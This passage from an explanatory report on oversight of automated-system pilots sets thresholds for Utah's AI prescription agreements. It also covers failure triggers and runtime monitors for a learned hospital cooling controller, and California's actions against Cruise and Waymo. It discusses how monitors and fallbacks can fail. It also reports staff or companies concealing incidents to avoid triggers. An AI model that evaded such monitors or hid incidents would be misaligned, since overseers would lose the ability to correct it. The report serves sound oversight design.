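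The hospital also has a reason to worry more about a false stop than a false go. If it keeps measuring after it expands, it can discover a false go and drop the controller when the licence comes up for renewal, but it will rarely discover a false stop, because nobody collects data on a controller that has been removed. With a one-year licence, 3.5% is a reasonable threshold, so the hospital should expand if it measures a 4% saving and the temperatures hold. A hospital that had to sign for five years should require 5%.

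### Limits on amending

An "amend" result can easily become a way to keep the pilot going, so the plan should state what the supplier may change, how long the next test will last, and how many more tests are allowed.

The number of tests matters most for mediocre controllers. Suppose the supplier's changes make no difference, and the hospital runs a new test of the same length after each amend result. A useless controller would eventually pass about 3% of the time, hardly more than before. A controller that truly saves 2.5% would pass 43% of the time with one retest and 59% with unlimited retests. The hospital could allow one retest and treat a second amend result as a stop.

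The temperature guardrail makes a go result harder to reach. With 91 days per controller, the measured rise in the average daily peak must be under about 0.07°C to stay within the 0.3°C margin. A controller that has no effect on temperature would meet this limit only 72% of the time. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, a controller that saves 5% without warming the building has a 57% chance of passing both tests (80% of 72%).

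So the hospital should treat a narrow failure on temperature as a reason to amend the pilot. It could stop the pilot only if the measured rise itself exceeds 0.3°C, which would happen with a harmless controller less than 1% of the time. It could also run the pilot for longer. The temperature guardrail needs 112 days per controller for 80% power, by the same formula that gave 91 days for the energy target. The plan should allow for the extra time before the pilot starts, because an extension looks suspicious once people have seen the results.

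### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

Utah has signed several agreements that let companies test medical AI on patients, but only some of them include numerical thresholds. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

Doctronic, which runs an AI health service, has software that renews prescriptions a doctor has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for its use. For 12 months, the state's Division of Professional Licensing would not enforce the rules that reserve renewals for licensed clinicians.

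A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or prescription label. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent version and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Controlled substances are excluded.

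Supervision loosens in three phases.

- In Phase One, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- In Phase Three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the software would act alone. Fierce Healthcare described Phase Two as a check of 10% of cases. The signed text supports neither account, but the state later moved closer to Becker's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now leaves Phase One separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions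 in that group and the office approves.

The change is an improvement. Under the original rule, most of the 250 patients could have been taking blood pressure tablets, and the software could then have started renewing blood thinners without supervision after doctors had reviewed hardly any of those renewals. The drug list has at least nine classes. If each counts as a group, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the software renews every class unsupervised.

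But a count only determines how much evidence the state will have, and officials also need to know what results the software must achieve. The agreement lists several benchmarks, including the share of requests the software approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor, but it sets no passing value for any of them. Doctors could agree with the software 85% or 99% of the time, and either rate would be consistent with the published text. For some benchmarks, it is also unclear whether a higher number is better, because a higher approval rate could mean better service or laxer checks.

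State officials describe a stricter arrangement. According to the office's FAQ, a company advances only after it meets the benchmarks in its agreement, and the office publishes the agreed standard. Officials may well have figures in mind for Doctronic, but the public hasn't seen them and so can't check the decision against them.

### Doctronic's first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

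A second doctor then looked at those disputed cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor questioned nine, and the second approved about six of those. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91 that the first approved and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86 of the 100.

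If the state had set a threshold, it would have had to choose in advance which of these figures to use. With a pass mark of 95%, Doctronic would fail if judged by the first doctor's opinion and pass if judged by the combined opinion.

The sample was small, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The company has an interest in high agreement, but that doesn't mean its doctors misjudged any cases. They did sometimes disagree with the software, calling 31% of its referrals to a doctor overcautious. The state has since rightly started an independent review.

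Doctronic could address the overcaution by changing the software, which co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare it could "tune" to approve more renewals. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic changes the software, the 91% will apply only to the old version, and the count of reviewed cases should start again for the kinds of cases the change affects.

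There is much less evidence of benefit. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence that the software helped patients. The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect core safety data first and economic and health outcomes later. The agreement postpones measuring patient satisfaction and how long a renewal takes until Phase Three. Establishing safety first makes sense, but the pilot was still in Phase One after seven months. If it stayed there for the rest of the year, officials would have to decide on its future knowing little about its benefits.

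### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April 2026 and strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the software was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires a doctor to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

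The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal before it went out. They pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and invited the board to look at the data with them. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

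The state has the better argument about the immediate danger, since a doctor was approving each prescription. But the board is mainly concerned about what happens when doctors no longer do so. Officials replied that the company would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two. The agreement set no pass mark for this, so the board had to trust officials to judge it. With a pass mark, the two sides could have argued about whether 95% was high enough.

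In response to the objection, the state set up a joint working group with the board and took butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (a heart rhythm drug) off Doctronic's list.

### Whether Utah extended the pilot

Doctronic's 12-month term began with the last signature, on 24 October 2025, but the software didn't go live until December or January, so about two months passed before the pilot treated anyone. The agreement allows a single extension of up to 12 months. Doctronic had to request it at least 30 days before the term ended, by about 24 September 2026, and the office had to answer before the term expired.

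On 24 October 2026, the office's FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision and recorded no such decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a news report of 4 November, mentions that the state kept the programme after the board's protest but doesn't mention an extension. So there is no public confirmation either way. If the office didn't extend the agreement, the relief ends and the old rule applies again, according to the FAQ.

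### Pass marks at Legion and Nolla

Utah's later agreements do set numerical thresholds. One of them, covered in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (April 2026), lets Legion Health's software renew prescriptions for a narrow set of psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

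Nolla Health's app writes first prescriptions, which neither renewal system does. It examines photographs of a patient's face, grades the acne, and chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and ends a year later, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

According to the office's FAQ, two independent Utah-licensed doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. The company can apply for the next stage only with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A hard stop is a rule that makes the app refuse or refer a patient, for instance because of pregnancy or severe acne. In the next stage, doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the app has issued them. Later, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

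Press reports agree that the first stage covers 100 patients but differ on the size of the second. HealthDay reports 400 patients, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* and ASCO AI in Oncology report about 500. ASCO AI in Oncology also describes daily reviews in the second stage, but the state's account contradicts this.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
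| What the software does | Renews about 190 common medicines | Renews some psychiatric medicines | Writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels |
| Cases in the first stage | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | 250 requests | 100 patients, according to the press |
| Agreement needed to advance | No published figure | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |
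| Cases in the second stage | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | 400 or 500 patients |

Nolla's conditions are clearly better than Doctronic's, and the state consulted the medical board earlier this time. According to HealthDay, a physician the board chose will oversee the prescription reviews.

The published conditions still lack a threshold for stopping a pilot. According to the office's FAQ, missing a benchmark "stops the advance", so an app with 80% agreement would stay in the first stage, with doctors approving every prescription. This protects patients for now, but an app can only advance or stay at its current stage unless officials use their general power to end an agreement at any time.

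### What a 95% pass mark lets through

Suppose Nolla's 95% rule applies to 100 cases, so the app passes if doctors disagree with no more than five of its prescriptions. If p is the app's true rate of agreement, which doctors would find if they reviewed an unlimited number of similar cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) (1 − p)ᵏ p¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 5

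where k is the number of disagreements and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 100. Since the state speaks of hundreds of cases, it is worth working out the same rule for 300, with up to 15 disagreements.

| True agreement | Passes on 100 cases | Passes on 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 62% | 57% |
| 96% | 79% | 85% |
| 97% | 92% | 98% |

With 100 cases, most apps with a true agreement rate of 90% would fail under the rule, and most at 97% would pass. Between those rates, the result depends heavily on chance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real-world cases. If its true rate in Utah is exactly 96%, it has about a one in five chance of failing on 100 cases. Using more cases would make apps above the pass mark more likely to pass and apps below it less likely, but an app exactly at the mark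 would still pass a little over half the time.

Legion's pass marks are much tougher. To exceed 98% on 250 requests, it can have at most four disagreements. Software with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass that stage 89% of the time, but would then have only a 46% chance of exceeding 99% on the next 1,000 requests. It would pass both stages about 41% of the time. The state may want a standard this strict for psychiatric medicines, but it should know that the standard it has set is probably above 99%.

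The state could easily add a stop threshold to Nolla's rule by ending the pilot if doctors agreed with fewer than 90 of the first 100 prescriptions. If they agreed with 90 to 94, the state could ask for changes and another 100 cases. With these thresholds, the state would end the pilot after the first 100 cases 90% of the time for an app with a true agreement rate of 85%, but only about 1% of the time for one with a rate of 95%.

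The state also has to define what counts as agreement when two doctors review each case. If each doctor agrees with the app 97% of the time and their judgments are independent, both will agree with it in 94% of cases, and at least one will in 99.9%. On 100 cases, the app would pass about 45% of the time if both doctors had to agree with it, and practically always if one was enough.

### Whether agreement measures safety

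The best argument for measuring agreement with doctors is that they make these decisions now, so software that decides as they do should be about as safe as current practice. Agreement can also be measured quickly, without waiting for patients to come to harm, and disagreements identify exactly which cases reviewers should investigate.

But a high agreement rate can mean very little if most requests are easy. Suppose doctors would approve 95% of renewal requests. Software that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 95% of the time and meet Nolla's pass mark. Software that approved a random 95% of requests would still agree with them about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

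Doctronic's results hold up fairly well against this objection. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended about 66 renewals that the first doctor accepted and six or seven that the doctor questioned. It also made about 19 referrals that doctors agreed with and nine that they found overcautious. If doctors would have renewed those nine, they would have approved about 74 of the 100 requests. Software that approved everything would then have matched their decisions 74% of the time, compared with 85% for Doctronic's.

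Statisticians correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Here chance would give about 61% agreement, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or roughly 0.6. The software is evidently distinguishing between cases. A pass mark on kappa, or separate pass marks for renewals and referrals, would be harder to meet by approving nearly everything.

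Doctors also disagree with one another. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed among themselves. This is encouraging, but disagreement among doctors limits how high a pass mark can reasonably be. If two doctors agree in 91% of cases, a competent doctor taking the same test would score at least 95 out of 100 only about one time in ten. Doctors may agree more easily on acne than on renewals across 191 drugs. Before setting the pass mark, the state could measure how often doctors agree on renewals by having two of them judge the same cases independently.

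More seriously, the doctor and the software can make the same mistake. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell and the software didn't ask, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to make the pilot depend on access to patients' existing health records. With those records, a reviewer could find errors even in cases where the doctor and the software agreed. Reviewers who see the software's recommendation first may also tend to go along with it, but that is a problem of supervision more than of thresholds.

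Doctronic's pre-pilot evidence shows how loose a measure of agreement can be. The company's proposal cites its study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases but its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The figures can differ this much because different illnesses often call for the same treatment. But the 99.2% figure depends heavily on how similar two plans had to be to count as a match. The study also covered urgent care, which is a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

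A plain agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it concerns an allergy tablet or a blood thinner. Doctronic grades its disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and as of the state's three-month update, none had ranked above "minor-to-moderate". The state could set a threshold based on severity, for instance by sending a group of medicines back to full review after any disagreement that an independent doctor rates as serious.

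Nolla's ban on missed hard stops is aimed more directly at safety, but it only tests the app if enough patients trigger one. If three of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have severe acne, a perfect record means the app got three cases right. Even a long clean record doesn't rule out rare harm. The state could add invented patients with a known pregnancy, a dangerous interaction or photographs showing a severe case, and require the app to refuse or refer every one. It could run 200 such cases in the first week without putting anybody at risk. Each has a known right answer, so the result wouldn't depend on whether two doctors agreed.

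## Failure triggers that halt the system early

The plan needs failure triggers that apply from the first day, because the go and stop thresholds apply only once the hospital has its 182 days of data. If the learned controller overheats an operating theatre in the second week, nobody should wait until the end of October to act.

A complete trigger has six parts.

- The signal is the reading or event that staff or software watch.
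- The threshold is the value at which they must act.
- The time window is how long the signal must stay past the threshold, or the period over which events count.
- The action is what happens next.
- The responsible person carries out the action or checks that the software has done so.
- The condition for restarting is what someone has to show before the system runs again.

The last two, a named person on duty and a restart condition, are easy to leave out. An alarm on a Sunday in August may go to an inbox that nobody reads if nobody has been assigned to respond. Without a restart condition, the hospital and the supplier will have to negotiate one while the supplier is pressing to get its controller running again.

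### Fallback, suspension and termination

A fallback immediately returns control to the baseline, but it need not end the pilot. For example, the hospital might go back to its old rules for two hours on a humid afternoon and return to the automated system in the evening. A suspension halts the pilot until the supplier or the hospital has met stated conditions, and a termination ends the pilot.

Each action should be under separate control. Software has to start a fallback, because a theatre can warm up before an engineer answers the phone. The duty engineer should be able to order a suspension once a trigger has tripped, without first proving that the controller was at fault. Only the body that chooses between go, amend and stop should be able to terminate the pilot, because termination gives up the chance to find out whether a repair works.

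Staff will hesitate to terminate a pilot for anything short of a disaster if they have no other action available. But if they can only fall back to the old rules, a controller that fails every hot afternoon can remain in the pilot until the end, with the old rules used whenever conditions are difficult. The hospital could address this by suspending the pilot if the old rules have to take over on more than ten of any 30 days assigned to the learned controller.

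### Four kinds of trigger

The cooling plant needs four triggers, because each catches a problem that the others would miss or catch too late.

| | Hard limit | Rising rate | Untested conditions | Lost data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Temperature in any operating theatre | Days with a breach of the ceiling | Outdoor temperature, and chillers in service | Age of the newest sensor reading |
| Threshold | 2°C above the ceiling | A running score above 2.89 | Hotter than any day in the training records, or a chiller out of service | 15 minutes |
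| Time window | 10 minutes | Built into the score | One reading | One check |
| Action | Fallback, then suspension | Suspension | Fallback | Fallback |
| Responsible person | Duty engineer | Energy manager | Duty engineer | Duty engineer |
| Condition for restarting | Cause found and repair tested | Cause found, score reset to zero | Two hours back within the tested range | One hour of complete readings |

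The hard limit has to be well above the ordinary ceiling. A controller that breached the ceiling on 2% of days, the rate under the old rules, would have an 84% chance of at least one breach in 91 days. A rule that halted the pilot at the first breach would therefore probably stop a controller that performed as well as the old rules. Ordinary breaches should count toward the rate trigger instead.

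The trigger for untested conditions halts the system before anything has gone wrong. If a learned controller's training records stop at 34°C, nobody has evidence that it will behave sensibly on a 38°C day, although it may. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, uses the same idea. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions for which a company designed its system.

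A dead sensor can look the same on a screen as a calm afternoon, so lost data should trigger a fallback. A sensor that keeps sending the same number is harder to notice, so the software should also treat a reading as missing if it hasn't changed for several hours. Long gaps also disable the other three triggers, so the hospital should suspend the pilot if it loses more than, say, 5% of readings in a week.

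### Handing control back to the old rules

A fallback in a physical plant requires a monitor, which is separate software that checks each setting before the plant receives it. Every five minutes, the learned controller proposes a water temperature. The monitor checks that the readings are recent, that conditions are within the tested range, and that the building should stay below its temperature ceiling. If all three checks pass, the monitor sends the proposed setting to the plant. Otherwise, it sends the setting from the old rules, which must keep running in the background so that a setting is always ready.

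Engineers have long used this arrangement. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) reviews several forms of it, including the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. The harder problem is making sure the backup can still keep the system safe when it takes over.

Suppose the learned controller has let the water warm up to save energy, and the outdoor temperature jumps at three o'clock. The old rule-based controller would have kept the water colder going into the afternoon. If it takes over when the building is already warm, it may exceed the temperature limit even with every chiller at full power. The handover would have worked, but an hour too late to prevent the breach.

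The mathematical guarantees for such systems tend to assume that this problem won't arise. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a monitor for learned driving software that starts with a risk budget for the whole trip. At each step it divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, lowers the resulting limit in dense or changing traffic, and replaces any action whose estimated risk exceeds it. In four driving simulations, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. But the proof that every action stays within its limit assumes that a sufficiently safe alternative always exists, which is not true on the hot afternoon. It also assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, which they would not be with a badly placed temperature sensor.

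The monitor can reduce the danger by checking whether the old rules could still hold the ceiling after the proposed action. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a small drone flying through a narrowing canyon in a laboratory. The software allowed an action only if no position the drone might reach touched an obstacle and the drone could still get back to where it was. Otherwise a backup controller chose the action. The software also learned from recent flight data how strongly air currents were pushing the drone, so it intervened less often than if it had always assumed the worst. The researchers note that the method doesn't cover abrupt disturbances, such as a person shoving the drone. The hospital's equivalent would be a chiller failing just as the old rules take over.

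It also matters what a guarantee covers. Malaniya and colleagues' method, CALF-Wrapper, switches between a learned controller and a backup, based partly on the learned controller's own estimate of future reward. If the backup is certain to bring the system into a target range and keep it there, the combination will too, under the stated assumptions. But the method doesn't prevent the system from breaking limits on the way. If a hospital relied on it to control its operating theatres, the temperature would eventually return to the right level but could go outside its limits during an operation.

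*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether to switch a controller on at all. The software recommends deploying or not deploying, or it abstains, in which case conventional control continues. The operator first writes a "deployment contract" listing the expected range of operating conditions, the highest acceptable chance of failure and the fallback controller. In the paper's tests, 4.4% of the controllers the software approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The guarantee covers only the conditions in the contract, so an operator would still need a trigger for untested conditions.

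Of these four studies, only the drone experiment used a real machine. CALF-Wrapper ran in four simulated environments, and DEPLOY-RL ran on a digital model of a paper mill and a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The fallback in the BCOOLER trials is still the most relevant precedent for real buildings.

Handovers can also fail for more ordinary reasons. An engineer may have changed a valve without updating the old rules. The old rules may also have accumulated an error while they were not in control, which makes them change the cooling abruptly when they take over. If the monitor switches at exactly 34°C, the two controllers may swap every few minutes while the temperature stays near that value, which wears the chillers. The two-hour wait before restarting prevents this rapid switching.

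The coin-toss design gives the hospital plenty of practice at switching controllers. With 91 random pairs of days, it will switch about 136 times, and about half of those switches will return control to the old rules. But every switch happens at midnight, when the plant has spare capacity, so the hospital should also rehearse a few handovers on warm afternoons, with engineers standing by, before it relies on one in a heatwave.

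### A running score for ceiling breaches

Suppose the hospital accepts the 2% breach rate under the old rules but would find 6% unacceptable. Two breaches in a fortnight might be bad luck or the start of a serious problem, and staff will disagree about which unless the plan contains a rule for deciding.

A cumulative sum, usually shortened to CUSUM, is a running score that rises with each bad day and falls slightly with each good one:

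Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

where Sₜ is the score after day t, and xₜ is +1.10 if there was a breach that day and −0.042 if there wasn't. The score starts at zero, never falls below it, and sounds the alarm above 2.89.

The two steps come from comparing the acceptable and unacceptable rates. A breach is three times as likely on any given day at a true rate of 6% as at 2%, so the step for a breach is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. A clean day is slightly less likely at 6% (94% against 98%), so its step is the logarithm of 0.94/0.98, or −0.042. The score measures how strongly the recent record favours the unacceptable rate over the acceptable one. Keeping it at or above zero prevents clean days in spring from offsetting breaches in July.

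Suppose the first breach comes on day 10 and raises the score to 1.10. Four clean days lower it to 0.93, and a breach on day 15 raises it to 2.03. Five more clean days lower it to 1.82, and a breach on day 21 raises it to 2.92, which triggers the alarm. If the third breach had come a day later, the score would have reached only 2.88, too low to trigger the alarm.

Three breach days within 12 therefore trip the alarm, but so do four within 39, which a simple rule of "three in 12 days" could miss. Only days assigned to the learned controller count, so 12 of them span about 24 calendar days.

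### False alarms and delay

Over 91 days at the acceptable rate of 2%, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 7%. Raising the threshold would make false alarms rarer, but the hospital would take longer to notice a real problem. The table compares the chosen threshold with a lower and a higher one, assuming that breaches on different days are independent.

| Alarm threshold | Fewest breach days that can trip it | False alarm within 91 days (true rate 2%) | Alarm within 91 days (true rate 6%) |
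|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | Two within 11 days | 26% | 87% |
| 2.89 | Three within 12 days | At most 7% | 64% |
| 4.00 | Four within 13 days | 1% | 42% |

Even the chosen threshold would miss a tripled breach rate of 6% in about one pilot in three. At that rate, the alarm would sound in half of pilots by about the 70th day under the learned controller, after about four breach days, compared with one or two under the old rules. That delay is tolerable if a typical breach only makes a corridor stuffy, and the hard limit covers dangerous breaches. If the true rate were 20%, the alarm would sound in half of pilots within two weeks.

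The lower threshold would catch more bad controllers, but it would also suspend about a quarter of the pilots whose controllers are acceptable. Each false alarm leads to an investigation and some lost days, and after two or three, staff may start to ignore the alarm. A hospital should accept these false alarms if breaches would endanger patients, but it needn't if they would mostly cause complaints.

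Breaches cluster in heatwaves, so the real chance of a false alarm is probably higher than the figure in the table. The hospital can allow for this by also keeping the same score for days run under the old rules. If both scores rise in the same fortnight, the weather or a faulty chiller is the more likely cause, and the investigation can be short. The hospital should still suspend the system before investigating, because engineers who are allowed to explain an alarm away first will usually do so.

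### The suspension of Cruise in California

The hospital owns the cooling plant's sensors, but in many pilots the company running the system also holds the evidence about it, as California's regulator discovered in October 2023.

On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again.

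The taxi had already stopped after the collision, and pulling over may have made the injuries worse. Pulling over is normally the cautious response to a collision, but a fallback that is usually safe can cause harm in a situation its designers didn't anticipate.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day and showed them video from the taxi's cameras. According to the DMV, the video ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't disclose that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked for the full footage, which it received on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver.

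California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two legal grounds for suspending each of Cruise's two permits. The department suspended the permit to carry the public because it found that the vehicles weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the driverless testing permit because it found an unreasonable risk to the public and a need for immediate suspension. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* for driverless testing treats Cruise's omission of information as itself a source of risk, because it made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board.

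The decision depended heavily on Cruise's own account. On 3 October the DMV had seen a taxi brake hard for someone thrown in front of it, which would have been weak grounds for a suspension. Without the other agency, the DMV might never have learned that the taxi moved a second time, and it still needed Cruise's footage to see what had happened. Making misrepresentation a ground for suspension was a sensible protection, but it only helps if someone outside the company notices the misrepresentation.

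California's power lacked some of the six parts of a trigger. It had an action and a responsible body, but its threshold was the department's opinion that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation", with no number of incidents and no time window. To restart, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies "to the department's satisfaction", and the department set no time limit. Some discretion is unavoidable, since nobody could have written a rule for this particular crash. But if the department had published a list of tests for the restart, Cruise and the public would have known what counted as a satisfactory repair.

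California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes Cruise's permit as "revoked", although the DMV's order suspended it. In practice, the suspension became a termination without any further decision by the regulator. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver, General Motors stopped funding it, and the robotaxi service never returned.

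### California's steps between a warning and a suspension

In August 2023, before the crash, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet after the company's taxis had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. According to the Assembly's paper, the department had no formal power short of suspending or revoking the permit. It used that power against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.AI, in the years before the new rules.

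The California DMV announced new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules add several intermediate steps, which the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out for services open to the public.

| Step | What can lead to it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
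| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law | The company reports it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |
| Information request | An incident, including one that another agency or a member of the public reports | The company must supply records, which can include video |
| Restriction | A problem that doesn't require a full suspension | Fewer vehicles, a smaller area, certain roads or weather excluded, shorter hours, or a test driver on board |
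| Immediate restriction | An imminent hazard | The same limits, without advance notice |
| Suspension or revocation with 30 days' notice | A breach of the rules, misleading data or an unreasonable risk | The affected vehicles stop running |
| Immediate suspension or revocation | Misrepresented safety information, an open safety recall or an imminent hazard | The affected vehicles stop at once |

The rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the vehicles keep operating until an investigation is complete. A company can demand a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV must lift a restriction once it concludes from the company's data that the problem is solved.

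The notice of noncompliance is the weakest step. The Assembly's paper points out that it has no set penalty and that nobody has said how many notices would lead to a restriction. CMS took a similar intermediate step when it requested corrective action plans from companies in the WISeR pilot, and those requests were not tied to any published limit.

The DMV used its new power on Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, in November 2026. On 5 November three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an imminent hazard. The cars could still use other streets, and Waymo could test on freeways with a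 specialist behind the wheel.

This was a better response than the DMV could have imposed on Cruise in August 2023, because it came within a week and barred only the kind of driving that had gone wrong. A trigger based on all crashes would have missed the problem in construction zones, where Waymo said the latest incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, in which Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling.

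But the restriction came late in a long series of incidents. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions, according to Potter. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. With a published rate trigger, the DMV might have barred the cars sooner, or at least settled in advance how many incursions after the repair would count as failure. The restart condition is also vague. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but press accounts give no pass mark, such as a number of staged road closures the cars must handle correctly.

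### Whether strict triggers teach people to hide events

Critics argue that fixed triggers corrupt the data they depend on. If a third breach day suspends the pilot, a technician who likes the new controller has a reason to log that breach as a sensor fault. Many events are ambiguous, so the technician can do this without lying outright.

Even a little reclassification greatly weakens the trigger. If the true breach rate is 6% and staff reclassify one breach day in three, the recorded rate falls to 4%, and the chance that the running score raises an alarm within 91 days falls from 64% to 32%. The pilot would then look safer than it was, and people would trust it more because it had a trigger.

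The objection is right that triggers give people a reason to conceal events, but vague rules don't remove that reason. California had no numerical trigger in 2023, and according to the DMV, Cruise still left out the most damaging part of the video. Cruise's motive is unclear from the case, but people have more reason to conceal an event when the consequence is severe, and the only formal consequences then available were suspension and revocation. They have much less reason to conceal an event that leads only to a two-hour fallback or a restriction to certain roads.

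A signal that the people running the system don't control gives stronger protection. The hospital can send theatre temperatures straight from the sensors to a log that neither the supplier nor the plant staff can edit. California's new rules partly do this by letting the DMV demand information based on credible reports from the public or other agencies. Before these rules, according to the Assembly's paper, the department learned of stranded robotaxis only from social media and the news. Companies must now report them every quarter, even if there were none, so a missing report can no longer be taken to mean that nothing happened. The police notices are less secure because the officer leaves the notice in the vehicle after a traffic stop, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it.

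Concealing an event should also carry a heavier penalty than reporting it. California's rules partly achieve this, since misrepresenting safety information can lead to immediate suspension, while an ordinary incident may lead only to a restriction. The hospital's contract could end the pilot if the supplier conceals a breach, and require only the trigger's specified response if the supplier reports it.

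Some breaches will be sensor faults, so the plan must allow corrections to the record. The hospital can count every breach when it happens and remove it only after an engineer from outside the project has checked a second sensor and signed the change. If the alarm sounds in the meantime, the plant runs on the old rules for a few days until the engineer has finished.

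## What a short pilot cannot show about rare harm

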